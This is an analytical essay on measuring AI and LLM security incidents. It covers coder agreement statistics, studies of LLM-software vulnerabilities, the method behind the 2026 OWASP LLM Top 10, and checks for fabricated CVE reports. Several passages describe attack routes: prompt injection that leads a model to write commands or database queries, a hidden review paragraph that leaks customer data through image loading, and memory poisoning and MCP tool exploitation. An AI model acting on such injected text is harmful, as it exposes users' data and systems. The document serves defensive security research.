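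Two of the researchers tested the form on 16 incidents and then revised its questions, sections and explanations. Three of them then used the revised form on five incidents, and their answers had an average Jaccard index of 0.71. This index is the number of labels that coders share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If one coder lists financial loss, a data leak and a broken law, and another lists financial loss, a data leak and physical damage, they share two of four labels and score 0.5.

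The result is encouraging, but it comes from only five incidents, and the coders had helped to design the form. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was lower, at around 0.55, though that figure is a poor guide to current models. In late 2025 the European standards body ETSI chose the taxonomy as the basis for a reporting standard, so many more people may soon test it.

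### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often prefer Cohen's kappa to the Jaccard index when coders choose from a fixed list, because kappa corrects for agreement that occurs by chance and the Jaccard index does not.

Suppose two coders label the failed component in 100 records as either "software" or "model". Both say "software" for 70 records and "model" for 10. They disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying "software" for 10 of them.

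| | Second coder: software | Second coder: model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: software | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First coder: model | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Their raw agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. But each coder says "software" 80 per cent of the time, so they would often agree even if they assigned the labels at random in those proportions. Both would say "software" for 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the records and "model" for 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, which makes the chance agreement 0.68. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

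(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By one common convention, 0.375 is "fair" agreement, and only values above 0.6 are "substantial". The estimate is based on only 100 records, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.62.

Each coder classified 20 per cent of the records as involving a failure of the model, but they agreed on only 10 of the 30 records that at least one of them put in that group. Comparing the totals alone would have hidden this disagreement. A study of those failures would examine quite different cases depending on whose labels it used.

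One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. If the coders had agreed on 40 software records and 40 model records and disagreed on the other 20, with 10 disagreements in each direction, their raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.60. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to a dominant label. It gives 0.71 for the original example. Publishing the table of counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

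The 20 disagreements are more useful to the team than the score. If most of them concern unsafe model files, which one coder blames on the loading software and the other on the model, a single written rule could resolve them. The coders should then try the rule on new records, because agreement on cases they have already discussed is weak evidence that the rule works. They should also calculate kappa for each field, since the average can be good even if they hardly agree on one field.

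### Two studies of language model software

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether flaws in language model software are distinctive, mostly because they included different records.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that contained terms such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain". They sorted the 133 affected software packages by purpose. Packages built mainly for language models accounted for 226 advisories, general tools that language-model systems often use for 34, and unrelated software for 35. Two coders then assigned each of 100 advisories, drawn at random from the first two groups, to one or more OWASP categories.

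In the full set, code injection appeared 24 times, and command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data each appeared 22 times. Shifat and colleagues found no weakness type unique to language models and concluded that this software mostly inherits old kinds of flaws.

That is good evidence that developers are repeating familiar mistakes, but weaker evidence that nothing about the attacks is new, because almost every type on the weakness list predates language models. If a hostile prompt makes a model write a system command and the software runs it, "command injection" is a correct label, but it doesn't show that the attack went through a model. The researchers make this point too, and recommend using the weakness types and OWASP's categories together.

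The OWASP labels do show some of these routes. The coders found prompt injection in 18 advisories, and 10 of those also involved excessive agency, in which a model has more power to act than it should. In one case, an attacker's text influenced a model's instructions to a tool, and the tool executed them because nothing had checked them.

The most common category was supply chain, with 44 advisories. This count may reflect the sample more than attackers' behavior, since a flaw in any open-source package is a supply chain risk for everyone who installs it. Another 37 advisories had more than one label, which Shifat and colleagues interpret as a sign of multi-step attacks. Some clearly involved such attacks, but a simple flaw can also get two labels when the categories describe different aspects of it.

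The two coders had a kappa of 0.76 and an AC1 of 0.95. The gap probably has the same cause as in the worked example. Most advisories don't belong to any given category, so if the coders decided yes or no for each category, most of their answers would have been "no". Because the study reports one figure for all the categories, readers can't tell how well the coders agreed on prompt injection.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied a much stricter filter. They took the names of 230 open-source components from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and found 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities for them in three public databases. Five security researchers traced the attacks from the attacker's input to the operation that caused the damage. They kept a vulnerability only if a language model's output or decision was a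 necessary part of the attack.

Only 41 flaws (1.4 per cent) passed. CVE-2024-11394, which failed, lets a malicious model file run code when the Transformers library loads it, even if the model is never used. CVE-2024-12911, which passed, affects LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data. LlamaIndex ran database queries that a model had written, so an attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the machine.

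Four types of injection accounted for 27 of the 41 flaws, or 65.9 per cent, but the same four types can account for at most 23 per cent of the 295 advisories in the GitHub study.

The filter explains most of this difference. A language model produces text, which does no damage to a computer until other software acts on it, for instance by running it as code or sending it to a database. Flaws that let this happen are usually injection flaws. The filter removes flaws that can be exploited without a model, such as those that let an attacker read a forbidden file through an ordinary web request or crash a program through a badly designed text search.

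Suppose a collection has 100 advisories, and a model is necessary in 20 of them. If 13 of those 20 are injection flaws, along with 12 of the other 80, injection makes up 25 per cent of the collection but 65 per cent of those 20. The filtered flaws differ from the rest in how the attacker reached them, and the higher percentage doesn't require a new type of weakness.

Ma and colleagues call the difference in weakness types significant but report no statistical test. With only 41 flaws, the true share behind the 65.9 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent. Even the lower figure is well above 23 per cent, but the studies also covered different packages and years. The researchers were careful to label every vulnerability independently before discussing it, but they don't report how often they agreed. They also excluded cases with too little evidence, so 41 may be an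 undercount.

Their comparison group needs more caution. It contains 75 flaws in language model software that didn't involve the model's behaviour. That seems too few to be a full count, given that the GitHub study found 226 advisories for such packages in about a year. The paper's severity figures are also inconsistent. It rates 51.2 per cent of the 41 flaws as critical, but this is 15.5 percentage points above the comparison group in the abstract and 28.8 points above it in the results section.

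The distinction seems useful in practice. The official fixes for the 41 flaws changed a median of 43 lines of code, against 14 in the comparison group. On average, AI repair tools fixed 25.8 per cent of the 41 flaws, about 11 percentage points less than in the comparison group. Many of their attempts either left part of the attack possible or broke a legitimate function, for example by rejecting any database query that contained the word "attach".

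### Adding labels from a language model

Human coders are slow, so teams look for ways to label records automatically. One method derives the attack technique from the weakness type, using standard tables that link weaknesses to attack patterns and attack patterns to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. But a weakness type alone doesn't determine how an attacker will use a flaw. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined the method's results for 39,156 CVE records from 2024. The method gave 88 per cent of the records at least one technique, but the median labelled record received eight. More than half received the same one, which involves tricking a computer into running the wrong program. The method even assigned closely related techniques to a flaw that only let attackers run scripts on a web page.

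The researchers, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, therefore started from 1,207 CVE records that MITRE's analysts had labelled by hand. They used 1,086 to train a small classifier that ranks 57 techniques for each record, and kept 121 for testing. Their main score, recall@5, is the share of the analysts' techniques that appear among the classifier's first five suggestions. The classifier scored 0.686 in an early run, compared with 0.322 for a method that only matched similar descriptions.

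They then asked whether a large language model could supply more training data. The best model they tested, a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, agreed with the analysts on the test records with a micro-F1 score of 0.392, a measure that combines precision and recall. The model had scored 0.465 on a trial of only 30 records, so a team relying on the trial would have overestimated its agreement with the analysts.

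Adding the model's labels to the training data appeared harmful, then helpful, and finally useless.

| Experiment | Records added | Recall@5 with analysts' labels only | Recall@5 with the model's labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 297 | 0.683 | 0.633 |
| Average of five runs | 297 | 0.641 | 0.670 |
| Five runs, repeated | 297 | 0.682 | 0.670 |
| Five runs, corrected method | 297 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
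| Five runs, corrected method | 984 | 0.673 | 0.651 |

The first results were misleading because the researchers saved 40 versions of the classifier during each training run and reported the one that did best on the test records. This favored versions that scored well by chance. Three runs with identical settings gave results from 0.636 to 0.685. In the corrected method, the researchers chose the version using separate records and used the test records only once, at the end.

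The small falls in the last two rows could be chance, but there was clearly no gain. With 984 added records, the score that gives rare techniques equal weight also fell, from 0.177 to 0.151, and this difference is more reliable. More labels from the analysts did help, increasing recall@5 from 0.556 to 0.673 as the number of labels rose from 243 to 972.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that the quality of the labels limits the classifier more than the number of records. Their results fit this conclusion, but MITRE's analysts labelled both the training and the test records, so the classifier could also have learned the analysts' habits. The researchers note that agreement of about 0.39 is within the range usually reported between human analysts. Labels from a different team of experts might therefore have helped less than MITRE's own.

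The experiment also tested only one model's labels, and a stronger model might do better. A team can check this on its own records by having two people independently code a few hundred of them and comparing the model's labels with both sets. If the two people have a kappa of 0.8 on the type of weakness but 0.4 on the route, the team can't reliably judge the model's labels for the route until the coders have a clearer rule.

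## Turning counts into a ranking of risks

Ranking threat classes by the number of records with each label can put them in the wrong order, because the people or models that label the records make more mistakes with some classes than with others. A better estimate of a class's true size is the number of records with its label, times precision, divided by recall. Multiplying by precision removes the records that don't belong in the class, and dividing by recall adds back the ones that the labeller put elsewhere.

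| Class | Labelled records | Precision | Recall | Correct labels | Estimated true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 60 | 67 |
| B | 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 | 150 |

Class A has twice as many labels as class B, but B is probably more than twice as common.

The estimate is only as accurate as the measurements used to calculate it. If the team measured class B's recall on just 20 records, the true figure could easily be 0.4 or 0.8, which would make the estimate 225 or 113. When recall is very low, even a tiny error in it can double the estimate. Ten correct labels imply 500 records at a recall of 2 per cent and 1,000 at 1 per cent. The formula also can't account for events that never reached the team's sources.

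### Severity and exposure

Even a perfect count would not rank risks, because a common flaw may do little harm. To rank types of weakness, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) multiplies each type's frequency by its average severity, then by 100. It first scales both measures so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A weakness with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.9 scores 36, while one with a frequency of 0.8 and a severity of 0.4 scores 32. The rarest weakness always scores zero, however severe it is, so this method can't give early warning of a new type of flaw.

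MITRE also had to deal with bad labels. It flagged 9,468 of its 39,080 CVE records because their weakness types looked too general or doubtful, and asked the CNAs that had published them to check. The CNAs responded about 2,459 of them. One prolific CNA had often listed both a specific weakness and its more general parent, which inflated the counts for the general types until MITRE removed the duplicates.

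OWASP's list for ordinary web software, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), also takes exposure into account. Companies contributed test results from more than 2.8 million applications, and OWASP calculated the share with at least one instance of each flaw, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. A collection of incident reports can't provide such a rate, because nobody knows how many systems could have had an incident. Fifty reports about a feature found in 10,000 systems would be less alarming than five about a feature found in only 100.

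### The records behind the 2026 OWASP list

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications. Earlier editions relied on experts' judgement, but this one gave a quarter of the weight to public records. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) explains the method and tests the result. Lambros and Wilson lead the project that produces the list, though they call their analysis exploratory and separate from the official release. They fixed the main rules before seeing any results and published their labels and code, which makes the work much easier to criticise.

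The researchers collected 7,714 records from CVE, GitHub's advisories, OSV and the AIAAIC repository, and labelled 6,639 of them. They call all the labelled records incidents, but 6,297, or 95 per cent, come from the three vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, which collects reported harms and controversies. The "incident ranking" is therefore mostly a ranking of published flaws.

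The 20 possible categories were ten from the 2025 list, six new candidates, and four narrower risks that the project counts under broader ones. One reviewer, the project's author, labelled 1,200 records to create an answer key. The reviewer first labelled each record from its text alone, then looked at the votes of three language models and chose a final label. The answer key and 323 checks of individual classifications gave an estimate of precision for each category.

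Precision was 93 per cent for prompt injection and for supply chain risks, but only 31 per cent for hidden context exposure, in which a user extracts a chatbot's confidential instructions. It was lowest, at 13 per cent, for vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the numerical indexes that chatbots use to search documents. For one narrow category, the estimate of 33 per cent came from a single record, with a plausible range of 3 to 78 per cent. The analysis uses the 2025 numbering, so it is safer to match these categories by name. LLM08 refers to vector and embedding weaknesses in that numbering, but to hidden context exposure in the published 2026 list.

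The answer key also has problems. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75 per cent of the time, while the final label differed on 553 records, or 46 per cent. If the first figure covers all 1,200 records, the reviewer switched to the models' answer on at least 347 of them. Some of these changes were probably corrections, and others may reflect too much trust in the models, but it's impossible to tell which from one person's labels. A pilot in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares models' ratings of AI incidents with a consensus of experts, which is a stronger standard.

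### Two classifiers under one name

Lambros and Wilson seem to contradict themselves about records that fit none of the 20 categories. They first describe a vote among three models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, each of which could mark a record as out of scope. The vote placed 2,394 records, or 36 per cent, out of scope. Later they write that the 2026 classifier never marks a record as out of scope and assigns a category to every one.

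Both statements can be true if there were two classifiers, the three-model vote and a separate "base classifier", which they also call the "floor". This is the most likely reading, although their glossary describes the classifier only as a three-model vote. They say the base classifier inflated the raw counts, so its labels were probably used in the ranking. If so, more than 2,000 irrelevant records went into the 20 categories, and the ranking depends on the correction for precision to remove them.

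Lambros and Wilson describe the irrelevant records as real harms from AI systems, such as biased hiring tools and facial recognition that misidentifies people. This is also doubtful. Only 342 of the labelled records are from AIAAIC, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 irrelevant ones must come from the vulnerability databases, which would not list a biased hiring tool. Lambros and Wilson mention a better explanation themselves: they searched those databases for AI-related keywords. Most of the 2,394 are probably ordinary software flaws whose descriptions happen to mention AI.

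### Correcting the counts

The correction follows the same logic as the formula but treats precision and recall as uncertain. A statistical model combines each category's count with a range of plausible values for precision and recall, and produces 16,000 possible sets of true rates. Ranking the categories within each set gives every category a typical rank and a range that contains 90 per cent of its ranks. Sensitive information disclosure has a fairly narrow range, from about first to sixth, but many other ranges span ten places or more.

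Low precision lowers a category's corrected count, because many of its labels are wrong. Lambros and Wilson reverse this when they write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" for that reason. If 100 records have a label and its precision is 13 per cent, only 13 of them belong in the category. The corrected count could exceed 100 only if recall were below 13 per cent, meaning the classifier had missed more than 87 per cent of the true cases. Elsewhere they correctly explain that a category with 30 per cent precision appears to have more cases than it does.

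Low recall can push the counts up. Lambros and Wilson had no measurement of recall on the AIAAIC records for 16 of the 20 categories, so they assumed a value of around 1 per cent, with the range they would have got from seeing the classifier miss 100 cases in a row. They also assumed a precision of about 50 per cent for these records.

Suppose a category has ten AIAAIC records and five are correct. At a recall of 1 per cent, the formula gives an estimate of 500. The assumed range for recall runs from about 0.05 to 2.9 per cent, so the estimate could be anywhere from about 170 to 10,000. Lambros and Wilson call the assumption conservative, and it does make the final ranges wide. But it also lets a few news stories count as much as hundreds of security records, and the resulting high estimate comes from the assumption rather than from the team's observations.

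### The experts' vote and the blend

The other three-quarters of the ranking came from a survey in which about 29 practitioners scored the importance of each risk. That is far fewer than the hundreds of experts OWASP (2026) credits with contributing to the new edition, many of whom may have helped to write it. By comparison, 221 practitioners answered the survey for the 2025 web list, according to Kapernikov.

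To combine the votes with the records, Lambros and Wilson put both on a common scale that measures how far each risk is from the average. They gave the votes a weight of 0.75 and the records 0.25. They ranked three risks by the votes alone because they could not estimate how many cases their classifier had missed: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption (running up an operator's costs or exhausting its computers).

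The weights can matter a lot. In an invented example, risk X scores 1.5 on the vote and −0.5 in the records, while risk Y scores 0.8 on the vote and 1.8 in the records.

| Weights (vote/records) | Risk X | Risk Y | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 1.125 − 0.125 = 1.00 | 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 | Y |
| 80/20 | 1.20 − 0.10 = 1.10 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | X |

ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders chose 75/25 because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn practitioners' judgement. That is a good reason to give the vote more than half the weight, but it would support 80/20 or 65/35 equally well. Publishing the list under several weights would show which positions depend on the choice.

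It is useful to check whether the rankings agree before blending them. Lambros and Wilson calculated a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, and got 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The true agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to moderate. The interval is wide partly because they could compare only 17 of the 20 categories.

The five largest disagreements were these, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

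| Risk | Rank by vote | Rank by records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tool interfaces | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised use of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

### Why prompt injection came twelfth

The official list attributes the gap to defenders' success: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The security vendor Invicti's commentary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences work.

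This explanation would be more convincing if most of the records were of attacks. A company that blocks an injection prevents an incident, but a researcher who finds and reports the same flaw in a published product adds a record to CVE, so more defensive work could increase the count. The explanation also fits poorly with Wilson's own statement to ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Developers might still be limiting the damage by restricting what a model can do after a successful injection, but the analysis contains no data on that.

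Lambros gives a different reason in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). A CVE record describes a flaw in a specific version of a product, but a prompt injection often has no version number or patch, and sometimes no vendor who agrees that anything is wrong. This explanation seems better, given how few vendors' policies mention AI vulnerabilities and how rarely privately built chatbots appear in CVE. It is incomplete, though, because some injections do get identifiers, including the GitLab and Kiro Web flaws.

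The labels may also be responsible. Like the kettle review, an injection that leaks data fits both "prompt injection" and "sensitive information disclosure", but each record received only one category. Lambros and Wilson found that the base classifier put too many records under sensitive information disclosure. The 93 per cent precision for prompt injection means that the records given that label were mostly labelled correctly, but it does not measure how many injections the classifier put in other categories.

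A team could test these explanations separately. It could reread 200 records labelled as disclosures to count how many began with an injection, and check investigators' reports on hosted services for real attacks missing from CVE. To test whether defences had an effect, it would need companies to share how many injections they blocked and how many succeeded, before and after adding a protection.

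Prompt injection's twelfth place is uncertain, with a range from fourth to eighteenth. It is also a rank among 20 candidates. OWASP's statement that raw incidents would drop prompt injection from the top ten makes sense only if the new and narrower candidates could take its place, because it could not have fallen below tenth among the ten long-standing categories.

### Misinformation and weaponised models

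Misinformation has the widest gap in the other direction. Lambros and Wilson attribute its second place to AIAAIC's many stories about deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, and to some overlap between categories. A political deepfake, for example, can count as misinformation, as weaponised use of a model, or as an attack that gets past safety filters using images or sound. They suggest the experts ranked misinformation low partly because most cases involve harm done with an AI system rather than a flaw in one.

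Invicti draws a more alarming conclusion from the gap, that companies underestimate what happens when a model's wrong answer triggers an action. Its example is a coding assistant that invents a critical vulnerability and wastes three hours of an engineer's time. This can happen, but stories about deepfakes don't show how often it does. Lambros and Wilson warn that their figures measure how much the two rankings disagree, not how underrated misinformation is.

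The explanation for the 863 records of weaponised use doesn't fit the numbers. The analysis attributes them to a broad definition that includes disinformation and deepfakes. But even if every AIAAIC record belonged in this category, the other 521 would have to come from vulnerability databases, which describe flaws in products rather than what people did with them. Many of those 521 are probably misfiled software flaws. Checking a sample of 50 would be enough to find out, and anyone could do it because the team published most of the records' text.

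### Memory poisoning and tool connections

The remaining disagreements concern two newer threats. One is persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an AI agent stores and consults in later sessions. The other is exploitation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Lambros and Wilson found almost no records of either and think public databases don't yet reflect these threats. They say the experts ranked both in the top five, but MCP exploitation came seventh.

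Delay is a plausible cause, and the records hardly contradict the experts, because a range from sixth to twentieth mostly means there was too little data to rank these threats. Classification may have made the shortage worse. Llama 405B came out in July 2024, four months before Anthropic introduced MCP, so it had to recognise these attacks from the category's definition alone. A record about an unsafe MCP tool could easily have been classified under supply chain risks or excessive agency.

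### What the robustness checks tested

Despite the weak agreement, Lambros and Wilson conclude that the experts' ranking is robust, because better classifiers and a comparison with the answer key don't change it. But these checks concern the ranking from the records. None of them uses the vote, so they would have given the same results if the 29 respondents had voted in the opposite order. Only kappa compares the vote with outside evidence, and it showed weak agreement.

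In the first check, four "frontier" models labeled the records, and none did better than the base classifier. Balanced accuracy, which is recall averaged over the categories, was 0.863 for the base classifier and between 0.691 and 0.744 for the four models. Three of the four had voted on the records earlier. All four date from 2024 or 2025 and were well behind the best models available in August 2026, so the result doesn't show how a current model would perform.

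Balanced accuracy also understates the base classifier's main fault, which is that it assigns categories to out-of-scope records. About 38 per cent of the records in the answer key are out of scope, and the classifier gave all of them a category, so it mislabelled at least 38 per cent of the sample. Balanced accuracy gives each of the 21 classes equal weight. This keeps common categories from outweighing rare ones, but it also means that getting the out-of-scope class completely wrong lowers the score by less than five percentage points.

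The second check compared the base classifier's ranking of the categories with the ranking in the answer key. The correlation was 0.918, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and no other model was clearly better. This is good evidence that the classifier reproduces one reviewer's ranking of the categories in these records, even though it gets many individual records wrong. It doesn't show that another reviewer would produce the same ranking, or that the databases contain a fair sample of attacks.

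Lambros and Wilson also tried their categories on 46 incidents involving AI agents that another OWASP team had collected and labelled. Their labels matched the team's in only 26 per cent of cases (about 12). They call this modest corroboration, but such a low match rate looks more like a reason to revise the categories or the classifier before relying on either for agents.

### The published list

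The blended result puts the risks into groups, but the analysis can't reliably rank the risks within each group. The official list follows the same groups but gives every risk its own number. Invicti shows this list with each risk's previous position.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Group in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Leading pair |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Leading pair |
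| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Middle |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Middle |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Middle |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Top of the lowest group |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Lowest |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Lowest |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Lowest |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Lowest |

Even the order of the first two risks depends on the method. The main calculation puts prompt injection first, while a simpler one that uses only ranks puts sensitive information disclosure first. Lambros and Wilson decline to order the last four. The analysis couldn't find a difference between misinformation, in seventh place, and hidden context exposure, in eighth, so it gives companies no basis for treating misinformation as more urgent.

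Commentators have paid most attention to excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list. The vote alone determined unbounded consumption's position, so public records did not contribute to the largest rise in the first edition to use them. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity singles out excessive agency as the risk where experts and records agree most clearly. Lambros and Wilson give sensitive information disclosure as their example of agreement near the top.

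All ten categories also come from the 2025 list, though one has a new name and several are broader. Persistent memory poisoning has no entry of its own, although the experts ranked it fourth of 20, while misinformation, which they ranked thirteenth, is on the list. The project evidently decided which categories could appear before the votes and records determined their order. This is partly justified because prompt injection now covers attacks that persist in memory and OWASP has a separate list for agents. But a reader of the list alone would not know that the experts ranked memory poisoning above most of the ten categories.

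Wilson may also benefit from the ranking, because he is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, advises readers to keep both of Wilson's roles in mind. Wilson's advice to restrict agents' permissions is sensible whatever the ranking. This conflict of interest matters more for the claim that evidence supports the list, because the people who made that claim also ran the project, labelled the answer key and reviewed the statistics.

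### When votes should outweigh counts

Expert votes deserve more weight when a threat is too new to have been recorded often. If attackers began poisoning agents' memories in June, a database that closed in July would contain few cases, and most organisations might not have had such agents for long. Experts who have seen attacks work on current systems know about risks that the count doesn't yet reflect.

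Expert judgment should also carry weight when a problem is rarely recorded. OWASP's web list reserves two of its ten places for risks that practitioners choose in a survey. One went to software supply chain failures, which are hard to test for and had the fewest occurrences in the data, but the highest average scores for ease of exploitation and impact. The other went to failures of logging and alerting, which the project expects will always be underrepresented in the data. Reserving places seems clearer than blending scores, because readers can see which entries depend on opinion.

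In either case, voters should have to give their reasons. A vote for memory poisoning that cites three successful attacks on products people use should count for more than one based on a conference talk about what might happen. Without reasons, nobody can tell whether people voted for a risk because it is a real danger or because it is fashionable, and a team can't know when to change its mind.

Counts should outweigh expert judgement when a flaw is easy to recognise, the sources cover it well and someone has measured the labels' precision and recall. Unsafe loading of model files nearly meets these conditions, since it affects published software and usually qualifies for an identifier. If the corrected count and severity put it near the top for three years while the experts kept it near the bottom, the experts would need a specific reason other than familiarity, such as evidence that hardly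 anyone uses the affected libraries. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that recent news and the previous year's list may influence voters, and averaging 29 votes can't remove a bias that most of the voters share.

Lambros advises companies to spend first where the vote and the records agree, and then to adjust for their own exposure. The adjustment matters more. The shop whose chatbot leaked a customer's details should worry about prompt injection whether it ranks first or twelfth, and can ignore memory poisoning if its chatbot keeps no memory between sessions. Agreement is a reasonable place to start, but it is weaker evidence than it appears if the voters have read the same advisories that the team counted. Waiting for agreement would also leave new threats until last, even though the main reason to ask experts is to get early warning.

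## Checking that a reported vulnerability is real

Corrections for precision and recall account for mislabeled records, but they can't detect a plausibly labeled record of a flaw that doesn't exist. Someone has to check the flaw itself. A study may have hundreds of records, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

### Five checks, cheapest first

The quickest check is whether the code cited in the report exists. A checker downloads the named version of the software and searches it for the named file, function and line numbers, which usually takes a few minutes. A missing function is a good reason for suspicion, but the reporter may have written down the wrong version, or the file may belong to another program. Anthropic (2026), which uses its AI models to look for flaws in open-source software, lists a finding in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP as an overflow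 in "sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc". That file belongs to a tool for detecting memory errors, not to FreeRDP, yet the finding has CVE identifiers. A script that rejected every report with a missing file might have rejected this one.

Version names are less reliable for language models. A name such as "latest" can refer to a different model next month, and a company can change its chatbot's hidden instructions without changing any version number. A report therefore needs the exact model, the date, the settings that control randomness and, if known, the hidden instructions. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the checker should record the finding as impossible to check rather than false.

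Next, the checker traces the path from something the attacker controls to the faulty code. A function that fails on very long names is harmless if the program only gives it names from a fixed list of short ones. Tracing the path requires reading code, which can take hours. Nobody can work out a language model's behaviour by reading its code, but most of the software around the model does the same thing every time. In the kettle case, the checker can confirm that the shop's software retrieves reviews, that white text survives conversion to plain text, and that the chat window loads images from outside addresses. If the software cuts every review to 200 characters and the hidden paragraph starts at the 300th, the attack fails whatever the model does.

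Running the demonstration takes more work because someone has to build the affected system, preferably from the official source and on an isolated machine. One run is often enough to confirm or rule out a flaw in ordinary software, although some flaws depend on timing. For a language model, one failed run is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, since an attack that succeeds one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

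An attack can also appear to succeed when it hasn't. A model asked for its hidden instructions or a customer's address may make them up. To rule this out, the checker can put a random string in a test customer's account and see whether that exact string reaches the attacker's server. Repeating the test without the planted review shows whether the review caused the leak.

Asking the maintainer takes up someone else's time, often a volunteer's, so it should wait until the report has passed the earlier checks. Maintainers know which configurations they support and whether a behaviour is deliberate, but they can be wrong or have reasons to deny a flaw. With AI products, it may not be clear whom to ask. If a shop's chatbot leaks data, the shop, the chatbot's vendor and the model's developer might all agree that the leak happened but each hold another responsible. It helps to record separately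 whether the maintainer could reproduce the behaviour and whether they consider it a vulnerability.

The last check is for duplicates. A search for earlier reports is quick and can be done at the start, but deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw requires knowing the cause of each. Anthropic's public list has at least four findings with two CVE identifiers each. The title of one, in the FreeBSD operating system, mentions two bugs, so two identifiers seem right. Both entries for another, in FreeRDP, have the same title, and the list doesn't show whether they are duplicates.

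For attacks on language models, the wording of the prompts doesn't reliably show whether two attacks exploit the same flaws. Fifty versions of the hidden paragraph that all rely on the chat window loading an image exploit the same flaws, and blocking outside images should stop them all. Retraining the model is a less useful test because it may stop only some of the versions, even though they share a cause.

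Doing the quickest checks first can save a lot of time. Suppose a team has 100 reports, and that for each one, looking up the code takes 5 minutes, tracing the path takes an hour and running the demonstration takes four hours. If 50 reports fail the code lookup and 20 more fail the path check, the team spends about 8 + 50 + 120 = 178 hours. Running all 100 demonstrations would take 400 hours.

### The fabricated SQLite records of July 2026

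Flaws in SQLite, a small database program used in phones, web browsers and many other products, get CVE records through the same process as flaws in AI libraries. In late July 2026, a new GitHub repository published 55 advisories within days. Many concerned SQLite, and others concerned libraw, which reads camera images, and ESP32-audioI2S, an audio library for small devices. Some of the advisories soon received official CVE records.

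*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slops* (Berger, 2026) describes how the security company JFrog tested six of the SQLite records. Each record described a supposed "use after free" flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The researchers compared each description with SQLite's source code, built the official releases in isolated containers, and ran the published demonstrations unchanged while using a tool to detect memory errors.

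| Record | Score | Problem in the description | Result of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | Named function absent from the affected version | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The supposed fix changed nothing in the file | Invalid database command |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Cited lines are a comment and an unrelated call | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | Named function absent from the affected version | Stopped at malformed input |
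| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Cites lines 3555 and 3575 of a 2,706-line file | Stopped at malformed input |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | Real function, but with the wrong arguments | Ran normally |

Three of the demonstrations failed before they reached the code in question. These failures alone are weak evidence against the reported flaws, because a careless researcher can write a broken demonstration of a real flaw. The source code is stronger evidence. For CVE-2026-51302, Berger noted the missing function, which SQLite's developers had added in a later version. He also examined the function that supposedly released the memory and found that it only recycles entries in a list, so the flaw could not work as described.

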